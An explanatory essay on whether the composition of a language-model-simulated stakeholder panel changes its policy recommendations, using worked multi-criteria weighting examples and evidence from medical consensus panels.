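# Does the Make-up of a Simulated Stakeholder Panel Change What a Language Model Decides?

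## What a simulated stakeholder panel is and how it reaches a decision

A simulated stakeholder panel is a group of invented participants, all played by a language model, that compares policy options and recommends one. Real stakeholder panels are common in energy, land-use and environmental planning. A ministry or research institute brings together an industry association, a union, an environmental group and others, asks what matters to each of them, and looks for an option they can accept. In the simulated version, a short written brief describes each participant. Changing a participant means changing a few lines of text, so an organiser can test, without the expense of convening real panels, whether the panel recommends a different policy when an NGO takes the industry seat.

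People who commission real panels have long argued about who should be on them. A planner could simulate panels with different members beforehand to learn which decisions depend on membership. This works only if the simulated panel responds to its membership for the right reasons. If its recommendation changes at random or never changes, the planner learns how the software behaves, not how membership would affect a real panel.

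### The parts of a panel decision

A language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. It has learned to predict how a piece of writing continues by training on a very large body of text, and further training makes it follow instructions. It usually picks its words partly by chance, so the same request can produce different answers. Its answers also tend to favour certain positions before anyone gives it a role. For example, when asked which energy policy is best, it will often favour one. That position is called the model default.

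The organiser gives the model a role on the panel, called a stakeholder persona, by writing a persona prompt that assigns the role and describes its interests. A prompt for an industry seat might tell the model to speak for energy-intensive manufacturers who worry about electricity prices and want faster permits. Unlike a real industry representative, the persona has no member firms to answer to and no confidential cost figures. Its positions come from the prompt and from what the model learned about such groups in training. Panel composition means which personas sit on the panel and how many there are of each.

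The decision procedure comes from multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for comparing options that are good in different ways. The members settle on criteria, such as cost, feasibility and fairness. Each member then gives every criterion a criterion weight, which shows how much it matters to that member relative to the others. A member's weights sum to one, so raising the weight on cost means lowering the weight on something else. An industry persona might put 0.4 on cost and 0.1 on land use, while a conservation persona might do the reverse.

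Weights express how much people value each criterion. A separate table, the score matrix, rates each option on each criterion, for example 4 out of 5 on ambition and 2 out of 5 on feasibility. An option's weighted sum is the total of its scores, each multiplied by the weight for that criterion, and these sums determine the ranking. Usually the members also deliberate, which means they see each other's positions and may revise their own.

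Real stakeholders disagree about scores as well as weights. A manufacturers' association and a nature group may well disagree about both how feasible a plan is and how much feasibility matters. A panel with one shared score matrix can't represent their disagreement about how feasible the plan is.

### A panel for Germany's energy transition

Ross and Ross (2026) built a full system of this kind and ran it on Germany's energy transition from 2025 to 2050. Before the stakeholders come in, the model plays five domain experts, in fields such as policy and technology, who agree on fifteen factors that shape the transition, including policy stringency, the role of hydrogen and public acceptance. Each factor has three possible states, and the experts fill in a table of how strongly each state of one factor supports or hinders each state of the others.

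Practitioners call that table a cross-impact matrix. Experts typically score the influences from −3 to +3, according to *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld, 2026), a follow-up that reuses the same matrix. A combination of states is consistent when every factor is in the state that the other factors together support most. The energy-transition matrix has five such combinations: two locked into fossil fuels, two in between, and one in line with net-zero emissions. Ross and Ross then simulate the period 10,000 times with random disturbances. Each run produces a pathway, which is a sequence of states from 2025 to 2050. The stakeholder panel chooses among such pathways.

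That panel has ten personas. Four represent economic interests: industry and utilities, investors, trade unions, and operators of the grid and other infrastructure. The other six represent civil society and NGOs, the environment, households as consumers, policymakers and regulators, regional government, and researchers who advise on policy. One model plays all ten, without a human facilitator.

An initial filter keeps pathways that occur often in the simulation or differ usefully from one another, and drops those with an implausible story, such as a country that decarbonises and then slides back for no clear reason. The panel reviews the remaining pathways, chooses four candidates and records why it rejected the others. It agrees on a short list of criteria (Ross and Ross give feasibility, ambition, equity, cost, robustness and acceptability as examples). At least one criterion must measure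 alignment with the climate target.

Each persona next proposes a weight vector, which is its full list of criterion weights. After the personas discuss the proposals, the workshop records one agreed vector per persona. The panel then agrees on a single score from 1 to 5 for every pathway on every criterion. The workshop uses each persona's weights to compute a weighted sum of each pathway's scores, and ranks the four pathways by their average sum across the ten personas, with each persona counting equally. The panel considers this ranking as it deliberates again and chooses a pathway, which need not be the top-ranked one.

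The record lists only the weights separately for each persona. One model writes the shortlist, criteria, scores and final choice on behalf of all ten parties together. A reader can therefore look up the industry persona's weights, but its influence on the other parts is spread through the transcript.

Ross and Ross describe one conflict between personas. The industry persona at first prioritized rapid expansion of the power grid, while the civil society persona gave more weight to public acceptance and limits on land use. Through deliberation, the panel agreed on a compromise pathway that reaches net zero with only a limited role for hydrogen. Emissions stay at a medium level until a decisive shift in 2035, and climate policy and the carbon price tighten late, around 2045. Ross and Ross present this pathway as the panel's preferred balance of feasibility, ambition and equity.

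The opening positions are about what one would expect from those two groups, so the persona prompts seem to have had some effect. The convergence is harder to interpret. When two real organisations compromise, each gives something up and has to answer to its members. When one model writes both sides and is instructed to reach agreement on each item, agreement is the expected result. It may reflect a good compromise, or it may be artificial consensus, meaning agreement that comes from the shared model or the discussion format rather than from the interests assigned to the personas. A single run isn't enough to tell which.

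The workshop's design also limited how far any panel could have moved the result. Ross and Ross framed the workshop to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050, and allowed a high-emissions or status-quo pathway only if the panel justified an exception. They also made sure that at least two pathways in the candidate pool ended in the best outcome state. This is reasonable for a study about reaching net zero, but it means that even a very different panel would mostly be choosing between ways to reach net zero. A swap of members that changed nothing here might still have changed the decision if the panel had a wider range of options.

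### The "wind tunnel" claim

Ross and Ross suggest that the system could do more than produce a single recommendation. Because the seats are configurable, policymakers could try different panel compositions and see how they affect the pathways that experts construct and the ones that stakeholders select. Their example is NGOs versus industry. They compare this to a "wind tunnel" for policy and call the general idea a virtual decision laboratory.

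Ross and Ross rest their case heavily on cost and speed. They argue that simulated expertise has a marginal cost near zero and that the framework can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months. They also say that testing many panels with real people would be too expensive and complicated, which seems right. It is hard to bring ten organisations together even once, and most research budgets wouldn't cover four more sessions with comparable groups, each with different participants. Ross and Ross also point to regions that can't afford conventional expert panels at all.

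The other argument for using a panel is that it leaves an audit trail. The workshop keeps a full transcript, along with the criteria, each persona's weights and the scores. Ross and Ross acknowledge that a simple rule, such as taking the most common state of each factor across all the simulated runs, could pick a pathway with fewer resources. But that rule would not show which trade-offs were accepted, and it would have no panel members to vary.

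All of this suggests that the experiment would be easy to run, but Ross and Ross did not run it. They report only one panel composition, the ten personas above. They show that someone could edit the list of seats, but any claim about whether the edit would change the pathway is a prediction.

They ran two kinds of stress test, but neither is a good stand-in for a change of members. One adds random errors to the experts' influence table, to see whether the scenarios still hold if the scores are somewhat off. The other adds random disturbances between 2025 and 2050. Independent random errors partly cancel, but a panel without industry might be biased in the same direction on every question that touches on costs, and those errors would add up.

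The follow-up has the same gap. Ross and colleagues take the matrix as given and calculate how a change in one factor spreads to the others. They repeat the calculation 10,000 times with noise added to the scores and find that the overall patterns hold. They rightly acknowledge that the matrix's consistent scenarios are "fixed points of a particular panel's collective judgement", not equilibria estimated from data. A different panel might therefore have produced different scenarios, but how different remains open.

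Some of the software needed to find out is public. The *PyCIB Cross-Impact Balance (CIB) Analysis Package* (Ross, 2025) handles the cross-impact stage and can combine the judgements of several experts with different weights, even when some of them cover only part of the table. A user with a separate table from each expert could therefore leave one out and see which scenarios remain. That would vary the experts who build the pathways, but not the stakeholders who choose among them in a later stage. Ross and Ross have released transcripts and data for that later stage but no code, so an outsider who wanted to try the NGO-for-industry swap would have to rebuild the workshop from their description.

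That outsider would also have to decide what the swap involves. The panel already has one seat for civil society and NGOs and another for environment and nature. Replacing the industry persona with a second NGO persona would keep the panel at ten but double the NGO representation. Removing the industry persona without replacing it would give each remaining persona slightly more weight. These two experiments could easily give different answers. In both, the finance and grid personas would remain and might still make much of industry's case.

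Engineers trust wind tunnels because they have checked the readings against aircraft that flew, and simulated panels need the same kind of check. *Silicon Reviewers* proposes one for simulations of the expert panels that evaluate research grants. AI agents would learn from past evaluations, and researchers would validate them against real decisions before using them to compare alternative panel compositions. The plan has no results yet, and AI may fail to capture dynamics that emerge only in groups, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Still, validating the agents first looks right. This is easier for grants than for energy policy, because funders have records of what their panels decided. It is hard to see what record could be used to check a simulated German union's choice among four pathways to 2050.

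### Three questions that are easy to run together

Suppose someone rebuilds the workshop with an NGO in place of industry, and the new panel picks pathway B where the old one picked A. Several things have to be true before we can conclude that industry's presence kept the old panel from picking B.

The swap may not have caused the change in output, because language models vary from run to run and the original panel might also pick B one time in three. Finding out requires a composition test, which compares many runs of each panel with everything except the membership held fixed. The result can also depend on which output is compared. The weights could shift noticeably without changing the ranking, or the ranking could change while the final deliberation still leads to the same pathway.

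Changing the panel's make-up has a systematic effect if it shifts the decision in the direction the roles would suggest, and the shift persists when the prompt is reworded and the model is changed. If swapping panel members favours land-use protection under one wording of the persona prompt and rapid grid expansion under another, the output has changed but the finding isn't usable. Finding no effect would be just as hard to interpret. The policy might be robust to who is on the panel, as a planner would hope, or the model might write much the same compromise regardless of the roles it is given.

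Whether the change resembles what real groups would do depends on fidelity, meaning how closely a persona's positions match those of the real group it is named after. A model could consistently play industry as a caricature, always against regulation and always worried about cost, across thousands of runs. The composition test would then show a clear, repeatable effect of the caricature. More runs won't fix that problem, so someone has to compare the personas with what industry associations and environmental groups have actually said and done.

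## How panel membership enters the result: the arithmetic

Part of a composition test needs no language model. Once the personas have their criterion weights and the panel has its score matrix, a spreadsheet can calculate how many members must be replaced before a different option wins. The same calculation shows why replacing members can leave the decision unchanged even when the members disagree strongly.

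### The panel's average weights

Ross and Ross write the panel's average weighted sum for a pathway p as

$$V_p = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\sum_{c} w_{r,c}\, s_{p,c}$$

Here R is the number of personas, $w_{r,c}$ is the weight that persona r gives to criterion c, and $s_{p,c}$ is the score of pathway p on that criterion.

The scores have no r attached to them, because all the personas share one score matrix. This means we can average the weights first and multiply by the scores afterwards:

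$$V_p = \sum_{c} \bar{w}_c\, s_{p,c}, \qquad \bar{w}_c = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} w_{r,c}$$

Panel composition affects the result only through $\bar{w}_c$, the panel's average weight on each criterion. Two panels with the same average weights will rank the options identically, even if one consists of ten moderates and the other of two opposing groups of five.

A reader of Ross and Ross's records could therefore delete the industry persona's weights, average the other nine personas' weights and recalculate the ranking. This is not a full test of panel composition, because the nine personas might propose different weights or agree on different scores if the workshop were rerun without industry. Doing both the recalculation and the rerun would separate the direct effect of losing industry's weights from the effect of everything else that changed.

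### How many seats it takes

Suppose a panel must choose between two grid plans, A and B, based on three criteria. A higher score on cost means a cheaper plan.

| | Grid speed | Local acceptance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of option A | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Score of option B | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Industry persona's weights | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| NGO persona's weights | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

With the industry weights, A gets 2.5 + 0.2 + 1.6 = 4.3 and B gets 3.2, so industry prefers A by 1.1. With the NGO weights, A gets 3.0 and B gets 4.2, so the NGO prefers B by 1.2.

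Write $d_I$ for A's lead under the industry weights (1.1) and $d_N$ for its lead under the NGO weights (−1.2). If NGOs hold a share x of the seats and industry holds the rest, A's lead on the whole panel is $(1-x)\,d_I + x\,d_N$. The two options swap places where this is zero:

$$x^* = \frac{d_I}{d_I - d_N} = \frac{1.1}{2.3} \approx 0.48$$

On a panel of ten, the result changes from A to B when the number of NGO seats rises from four to five. A leads by 0.18 with four NGO seats, and B leads by 0.05 with five.

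Moving one seat from industry to an NGO shifts the gap by 0.23, a tenth of the distance between the two personas. That is a small change on a scale from 1 to 5. If A had been ahead by half a point, replacing one industry seat would have left A ahead, and it would have taken three swaps to put B in front. A test that swaps only one seat out of ten can therefore easily show no effect on the decision, even with personas this far apart.

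Decision analysts more often ask how much a single criterion's weight would have to change for two options to swap ranks. They divide the leader's margin by the difference between the two options' scores on that criterion. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026) applies a version of this formula to 85 retired coal sites in the United States, or 3,570 pairs. On the panel with five seats each, B leads by 0.05 and scores three points higher on acceptance. The result is fragile because lowering the average acceptance weight of 0.35 by about 0.017 would tie A and B.

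The change the formula gives is feasible only if it doesn't push the weight below zero. On an all-industry panel, for example, A leads by 1.1 and is one point better on cost. Closing that gap through cost alone would mean cutting the cost weight by 1.1, but the weight is only 0.4. Changing the panel's members shifts several weights at once, so the flip point is the more useful number for panel composition.

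### How a model default can hide the effect

The arithmetic so far assumes that the personas keep to their roles, but a language model might drift back towards its default. Suppose the default weights are 0.45 for grid speed, 0.2 for acceptance and 0.35 for cost. A then scores 4.05 and B scores 3.4, so A leads by 0.65 under the default.

If both personas move halfway towards the default, industry's preference for A falls from 1.1 to 0.875, and the NGO's preference for B falls from 1.2 to 0.275. The flip point rises to 0.875/1.15, or 76%, so B needs eight NGO seats instead of five.

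Someone reading the transcript might notice nothing wrong, because the NGO persona still gives acceptance its largest weight (0.4, against industry's 0.15) and still prefers B. Role differentiation on acceptance has halved, from 0.5 to 0.25, but the two sides still disagree in the expected way. An organiser who tried panels with three, five and seven NGO seats would get A every time and might report that the policy is robust to who is consulted.

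If both personas move a fraction λ of the way to a default that prefers A by $d_0$, the flip point is

$$x^* = \frac{d_I}{d_I - d_N} + \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\cdot\frac{d_0}{d_I - d_N}$$

The first term is the old flip point, and the second is the shift that the default causes. The shift grows faster than the pull. B needs six of the ten seats when the pull is 25% and eight when it is 50%. Once the pull exceeds about 65%, the flip point passes 100%, and even a panel of ten NGOs chooses A.

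A default can also exaggerate the influence of a few seats. If the default favored B by 0.65 instead, the same halfway pull would put the flip point at about 20%, and two NGO seats would be enough to change the decision. In both cases, each swapped seat moves the gap by 0.115, half as much as before. The margin between the options is therefore a better measure of the pull than the winner is, because the winner can stay the same through many swaps.

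### When membership cannot matter

Some choices would come out the same with any panel. *Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding techniques in the sustainability arena* (Gallazzi, Muratori and colleagues, 2025) defines one option as dominated by another if it does no better on any criterion and worse on at least one. No set of weights can put a dominated option ahead of the one that dominates it. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) advises analysts to check for dominance before they ask anyone for weights, and to stop there if only one option remains.

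Dominance is rare among options that a panel has already shortlisted, but a weaker condition is enough to guarantee the same choice from every panel. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, describes an option's weight stability region, which is the set of all weights that keep it on top. For a weighted sum, if two sets of weights both put A first, so does any average of them. Therefore, if every persona would choose A on its own, any panel of those personas will choose A too. An organiser can check this in minutes by working out each persona's favourite separately.

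These regions tend to be large when the options are few and far apart. Danielson measures the distance to the edge with a stability radius, the smallest change in the weights that would make another option best. Swapping members can't change the winner if it moves the average weights by less than the radius. Swapping similar personas moves the average only slightly, so replacing an industry persona with a finance persona might do very little. With dozens of near-identical options, the winner can change with every swap while the chosen policy stays almost the same.

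Practitioners have long found that changing the weights hardly affects many decisions. The British government's 2009 manual *Multi-criteria analysis* reports that when interest groups try out their own weights, the same two or three options often come out best, though their order may shift. One reason is that options which do well on one criterion often do well on others, so it makes little difference how a group divides its weight among the criteria. Gallazzi and colleagues likewise point out that differences in stakeholders' weights need not lead to different preferred options. *AGORA* (Cho and Wu, 2026) reports an extreme case in transit planning, where a weighted-sum rule picked the same plan from a fixed list for all eight kinds of meeting.

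In an example from the manual, a family compares toasters. The father thinks his favourite, a Philips, would do better if evenness of toasting counted for more, so his daughter doubles the weight on evenness. The Philips gains, but the leading toaster, a Tefal, has the same top rating for evenness and gains just as much. Raising a criterion's weight helps an option against a rival only if the option scores higher than the rival on that criterion.

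This could easily happen to an environmental persona. Suppose the panel adds climate alignment as a fourth criterion, and both A and B score 5 on it. The NGO gives the new criterion half its total weight and halves its other weights, while industry gives it none. The NGO's preference for B drops from 1.2 to 0.6, because half its weight is now on a criterion where the options tie. Giving weight to climate has therefore reduced the NGO persona's influence over the choice, and B now needs seven NGO seats instead of five.

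Ross and Ross's workshop looks vulnerable to this, because pathways chosen for reaching net zero may score about the same on its compulsory climate criterion. The personas also settle their weights before the panel agrees on the scores, which makes the problem worse.

The standard remedy is swing weighting. A participant considers the step from the worst to the best level on each criterion and weights the criteria by how much those steps matter. Safety can then get a low weight if the cars being compared are about equally safe. The Government Analysis Function calls it invalid to set weights based only on how important each criterion sounds. A persona prompt that describes a group's interests and then asks for weights encourages the model to set them this way.

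### What the panel decides before the weights apply

The formula treats the scores, criteria and shortlist as fixed. But in Ross and Ross's workshop the stakeholder panel produces all three, so changing its members could affect the result much more than it would through the average weights alone.

The Government Analysis Function says scores should come from objective evidence or, failing that, from subject experts, and tells analysts not to rely on the stakeholders whose preferences the analysis is meant to capture. That separation justifies a shared score matrix. Without it, an NGO persona could argue that local opposition to plan A is worse than the others think and get plan A's acceptance score lowered from 2 to 1. Industry's preference for A would fall slightly, to 1.0, and the NGO's preference for B would rise to 1.8. The flip point would drop to 36%, so four NGO seats would be enough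 to flip the result.

The choice of criteria can matter even more. If a panel without NGOs never lists local acceptance, only grid speed and cost remain. A beats B on both, so no change to the weights can put B ahead. One persona that adds local acceptance to the list could therefore affect the result more than several that give it a high weight.

The effect of panel membership also depends on which plans are on the shortlist. Suppose a third plan, C, scores 4 on everything, so its weighted sum is 4.0 whatever the weights. Industry still prefers A (4.3) and the NGO still prefers B (4.2), but both rank C second. Averaging now selects A with up to two NGO seats, C with three to seven, and B with nine or ten; with eight, B and C tie. Without C, the fifth NGO seat decided the outcome. With C on the shortlist, increasing the NGO seats from three to seven doesn't change the decision.

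Adding C changes the winner but not the order of A and B, because a weighted sum with fixed scores compares any two options using only the weights and those options' own scores. Some other methods lack this property. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) reviews the problem in the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method that derives weights and scores from comparisons of two items at a time. In one version of it, adding a near-copy of one option can reorder the existing ones. Some of the method's defenders reply that a new option may legitimately change the context of the decision. For a simulated panel, such reordering is mostly a nuisance, since a persona could alter the result just by proposing another plan that has no chance of winning.

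### Averaging, voting and vetoes

Averaging is only one way to turn ten sets of weights into a decision. A majority vote counts how many personas prefer each option and ignores how strongly they prefer it.

Gallazzi and colleagues describe another family, the outranking methods, which compare options in pairs. One option outranks another if it does at least as well on criteria that together hold most of the weight, and if no "blocking minorities" among the remaining criteria count strongly enough against it. A does better on speed and cost, so in the simplest version, which omits the blocking test, B wins only if the average weight on acceptance exceeds one half. In that version, B's three-point lead on acceptance counts the same as a one-point lead would.

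With only A and B on the list, the three rules need very different numbers of NGO seats, out of ten, before B wins:

| Decision rule | Personas hold their assigned weights | Personas pulled halfway to the default |
|---|---|---|
| Average of weighted sums | 5 | 8 |
| Majority vote of members | 6 | 6 |
| Weighted majority of criteria | 9 | B never wins |

Once the default has weakened their preferences, the same six NGO personas still win a vote but lose when preferences are averaged. Voting preserves the composition effect here because a persona that barely prefers B still casts a full vote for it. This holds until the default's pull is strong enough to change the NGO's favourite, at about 65%. But voting ignores strength of preference, which a planner might want to know, so it treats a mild majority and a desperate minority as if they cared equally.

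Under a veto rule, a group needs only one member on the panel to affect the result. If each member can block any option that falls more than one point below its favourite, one NGO persona is enough to block A and one industry persona is enough to block B. When A and B are the only options, a panel with both sides present is deadlocked. When C is also available, it wins on every panel that has at least one member from each side, whether the split is nine to one or five to five. A majority vote on first choices would never select C, because nobody ranks it first. If the personas are moved halfway to the default, the vetoes disappear, because no option is then a full point below anyone's favourite.

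A minimum score on one criterion can also act as a veto. Averaging lets a good score make up for a bad one, and the Government Analysis Function suggests setting minimum levels where that is unacceptable. If the rule were that no plan may score below 3 on local acceptance, plan A would be eliminated before anyone proposed a weight. Members could then affect the result only by arguing over the threshold or the score.

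An average across ten equal seats is a poor model of the influence of a powerful group that could stop a policy alone, through the courts or by refusing to invest, because it gives that group only a tenth of the weight. An organiser who wants to know what happens when such a group joins the panel needs a rule that lets it block the policy.

Another option is to keep the rankings separate, as multi-actor multi-criteria analysis does by letting each stakeholder group set its own criteria and weights. *Adopting multiactor multicriteria analysis for the evaluation of energy scenarios* applies this method to four ways of supplying electricity to a German bioenergy village, and uses the separate results to show the groups' main trade-offs and possible compromises. SSH CENTRE's short guide to the method, *Multi Actor Multi Criteria Analysis* (2023), cautions that it does not resolve conflicts by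 itself and needs participants who are willing to cooperate.

When a group can't agree on weights, the 2009 manual similarly recommends carrying two or more sets of weights forward, because people can sometimes agree on an option without agreeing on why. In the grid example, separate rankings would show that C scores 0.3 points below industry's favourite and 0.2 below the NGO's, while an average would show only that C scored 4.0.

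## What happens when the members of human panels change

A calculation from the members' weights shows how far a change of members could move a panel's decision. The best evidence of how far it actually moves the decisions of human panels comes from medicine, where researchers have put the same questions to panels of different doctors since the 1980s.

These panels judge when a treatment is appropriate. In a format named after the American research institute RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, about nine experts receive a literature review and a long list of indications, short descriptions of patients who might get the treatment. Each expert rates every indication from 1 (highly inappropriate) to 9 (highly appropriate), first in private, then again after a meeting. Because a panel produces hundreds of ratings, even a modest shift in its views is detectable.

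### Panels of practitioners and mixed panels

*Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter, Adams and Shekelle, 1995) compared how two nine-member panels rated the appropriateness of spinal manipulation for low back pain. One panel had both medical doctors and chiropractors, and the other had only chiropractors. The mixed panel rated about 1,500 indications (Dynamic Chiropractic, *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low Back Pain*), and the all-chiropractor panel rated 1,570 (Shekelle, Adams and colleagues, 1992, *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back Pain*).

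Leape and colleagues (1992) made the same kind of comparison for carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears a narrowed neck artery to prevent strokes, and Scott and Black (1991) did so for gall bladder removal. Both studies compared a panel of surgeons with a panel of mixed specialties.

| Treatment | Study | Rated appropriate: practitioners only | Rated appropriate: mixed panel | Rated inappropriate: practitioners only | Rated inappropriate: mixed panel |
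|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal manipulation | Coulter and colleagues | 33% | 9% | 45% | 54% |
| Carotid endarterectomy | Leape and colleagues | 24% | 14% | 61% | 70% |
| Gall-bladder removal | Scott and Black | 29% | 13% | 27% | 50% |

In all three comparisons, people who provide a treatment approve of it more often, by 10 to 24 percentage points. They are still far from always approving of it. The chiropractors, for example, judged manipulation inappropriate for more indications than they judged it appropriate for. A simulated chiropractor who recommended it for everyone would reproduce the direction of the difference but greatly overstate its size.

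The same split appears inside mixed panels. Kahan and colleagues (1996) studied five panels that together rated six procedures. They grouped the panel members into doctors who perform the procedure, doctors in related fields and primary care doctors. On average, doctors who perform a procedure rated it about one point higher than primary care doctors did, which is enough to change many verdicts. For coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, the doctors who perform it judged 58% of indications appropriate, compared with 23% for primary care doctors.

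The exception was coronary angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery with a small balloon. Surgeons rated it appropriate for more indications than the cardiologists who perform it did. Professional interest therefore doesn't fully explain the ratings. Specialists may also know the evidence on their own procedure better, or know less about the alternatives, and the ratings don't distinguish between these explanations.

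*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) collected 22 studies that compared members within panels and 30 that compared whole panels. Specialty was the only characteristic with a general effect. Members favoured their own procedures and were more critical than others of performance criteria that applied to them. Nationality showed no consistent pattern across studies, although two panels can differ greatly. In one comparison, by Bernstein and colleagues (1997), a Dutch panel judged 37% of angioplasty cases inappropriate, while an American panel judged 1.1% inappropriate.

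### How much similar panels differ

Some disagreement between panels would appear even if the mix of specialties stayed the same. Chassin (1989) compared two similar panels of physicians that rated coronary angiography four years apart. The panels put 82 of 96 indications in the same category, and the share they called appropriate fell from 68% to 64%. No indication moved between appropriate and inappropriate, and the changes came in areas where cardiology had changed. The four-point difference is much smaller than the gaps in the table, but it comes from a single pair of panels.

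Similar panels agree less when the task is more open. Pearson and colleagues (1995) gave three groups of primary care doctors the same literature and the same draft flowchart for treating sinusitis. Two groups produced similar flowcharts, and the third produced a quite different one. Brown and Redman (1995) asked two groups of 27, both drawn from diverse specialties, to rank priorities in women's health. "Healthy weight" ranked first in one group, with 22% of the votes, and near the bottom in the other, with 5%.

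Lomas and colleagues (1987) measured both kinds of difference by asking two groups of people who had had a stroke, and one group of clinicians, to list the situations in which a stroke patient most needs to communicate. The two patient groups shared 52% of their items, while the clinicians' list agreed with the patients' lists on 37%. Replacing patients with clinicians lowered the overlap by 15 percentage points, but the two patient groups already disagreed on nearly half the list.

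Ross and Ross's workshop is more like these open tasks than like rating fixed indications, because its personas write their own criteria and shortlist. If people did that job, the results would probably vary quite a lot between panels with identical seats.

### Separating the seat from the person in it

Most of the medical comparisons involve only two panels, which makes it hard to separate the effect of specialty from the effect of the nine particular people on each panel. One forceful surgeon could account for some of an apparent effect of being a surgeon. Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, also object that much of the research treats all the ratings as statistically independent, although one person makes hundreds of them. This makes differences look more certain than they are.

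Their own experiment was much larger, with 346 participants in 20 groups. Half the groups contained only general practitioners (GPs), and half mixed GPs with mental health professionals. Each participant rated four treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain across 64 scenarios. For chronic fatigue syndrome, GPs rated cognitive behavioural therapy 1.2 points lower than the mental health professionals did, and behavioural therapy about 0.6 points lower. They rated antidepressants and a brief psychodynamic therapy about 0.3 points higher.

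The make-up of the group, by contrast, had no significant effect once the analysis allowed for each member's profession. Carpenter and colleagues take this to mean that GPs in mixed groups gave similar ratings to GPs in GP-only groups. That would be expected in the first round, which everyone completed by mail before seeing anyone else's ratings. Mixing the professions also made no significant difference to how far members revised their ratings between rounds. Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005), in *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement*, analysed the 16 groups that met in person and found about as much disagreement in mixed groups as in GP-only ones.

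A randomised trial, by contrast, suggests that panel members do influence each other. Campbell and colleagues (1999), in *The effect of panel membership and feedback on ratings*, asked health care managers and family physicians to rate 240 possible indicators of the quality of primary care. Managers gave higher ratings than the physicians, whose work the indicators would measure. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to see either both professions' ratings or only those of their own profession. Participants who saw both changed their ratings under the influence of the other profession.

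How readily panel members change their ratings may depend on who else is on the panel. Khodyakov, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Panel Composition and Topic on Stakeholder Perspectives*, ran three online panels (60 professionals, 60 patients, and 30 of each together) on the seriousness of health outcomes for mothers and children. Participants changed 55% of their ratings after discussion. Patients seemed more willing to change theirs in the mixed panel, while professionals seemed more willing in the panel of professionals only. The paper rightly offers this as a hypothesis, since there was only one panel of each type. Kahan and colleagues saw something similar among doctors, where primary care doctors moved further towards the panel's median than specialists did, and members who readily defer have less than an equal share of influence.

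Carpenter and colleagues' estimates also allow a rough comparison between the effects of a member's profession and personal views. Once the model accounts for profession and the other factors, a single rating still varies with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Suppose a mental health professional replaces one GP on a panel of nine. On a single question about cognitive behavioural therapy, the change of profession should move the panel's average by 1.2/9, or about 0.13 points. Personal differences between the two people would typically move it by about 0.28 points, roughly twice as much.

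If all nine seats switch to another profession, the profession effect is the full 1.2 points, compared with a typical chance difference of about 0.85 points between two panels on one question. Over many questions, the chance difference shrinks to about 0.37 points. Medical researchers can detect specialty effects largely because their panels answer many questions. A stakeholder panel that makes one choice among four pathways provides far less data for detecting such effects.

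The effect of changing a panel's members is also hard to isolate because the procedure often changes with them. The two RAND panels on spinal manipulation met in different years and worked from lists of slightly different lengths. Changing the form of the question can matter as much as changing the panel's specialty. Silverstein and Ballard (1998) had one nine-member panel judge surgery for aortic aneurysms in two ways. When the members rated appropriateness directly, 36% of indications passed. When the researchers derived appropriateness from the same members' estimates of survival, 49% did. This 13-point gap within a single panel is larger than the gap between Leape and colleagues' surgeons and their mixed panel.

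### Who speaks at planning meetings

People decide for themselves whether to attend a public hearing. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, coded thousands of citizen comments about housing at planning and zoning board meetings and matched the speakers to the voter file. Older people, men, homeowners, longtime residents and regular voters in local elections were overrepresented among the speakers.

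The attendees' views were also lopsided. In *Public Participation*, Sullivan reports that nearly two-thirds of them opposed new housing, based on the minutes from 97 cities and towns in the Boston area between 2015 and 2017. This was true even in places that had shown strong support for affordable housing statewide.

Part of that contrast may come from the question, since someone can favour affordable housing across Massachusetts and still object to a block of flats next door. The gap between speakers and residents on any one project could therefore be smaller than it looks. The minutes also can't show whether a board would have decided differently with another audience. They do show that opening a meeting to everyone doesn't produce a representative panel.

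Matching the audience to the town's age and home ownership might not fix this, since the people most upset about a project have the most reason to attend, whatever their age. A stakeholder persona called "local resident" is similarly ambiguous. It could represent the people who attend or the people who live in the town, and those two versions might well vote in opposite ways on new housing.

### Weights and the winning option

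Doctors rating a treatment don't normally state how much weight they give each criterion, but researchers can infer the weights from the ratings. Brown and colleagues (1992) did this for decisions about blood transfusions. The doctors agreed on the order of importance of four clinical factors, but the weights inferred from their decisions varied considerably. Evans and colleagues (1995) found that the policies doctors said they followed when prescribing drugs to lower blood fats did not always match the policies inferred from their ratings. A stakeholder's declared weights may therefore be a poor guide to what that stakeholder would accept.

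Multi-criteria exercises collect declared weights from people with opposing interests. According to the British government's 2009 manual, different weights often leave the same few options in front. This suggests that a change of members will alter the weights more often than the winner, and that when the winner does change, the new one will usually be an option that was already close. The manual gives no count of cases, so this is only a loose benchmark.

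### What to expect when seats change hands

If simulated stakeholders behaved like these people, giving a group more seats would shift the panel towards whatever that group provides and away from standards that others would apply to it. An industry persona should be more favourable than average to projects its members would build, and less favourable to targets they would have to meet.

In the medical evidence, opposed groups differ by roughly one point on the nine-point scale. That is an eighth of the scale's length, or half a point on the 1-to-5 scale that Ross and Ross use. If industry rated plan A half a point higher than the NGO did and plan B half a point lower, replacing an all-industry panel of ten with an all-NGO one would move the gap between the plans by one point. Replacing one member would move it by 0.1, less than half the 0.23 in the invented grid example, and so would change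 the choice only when two options were nearly tied.

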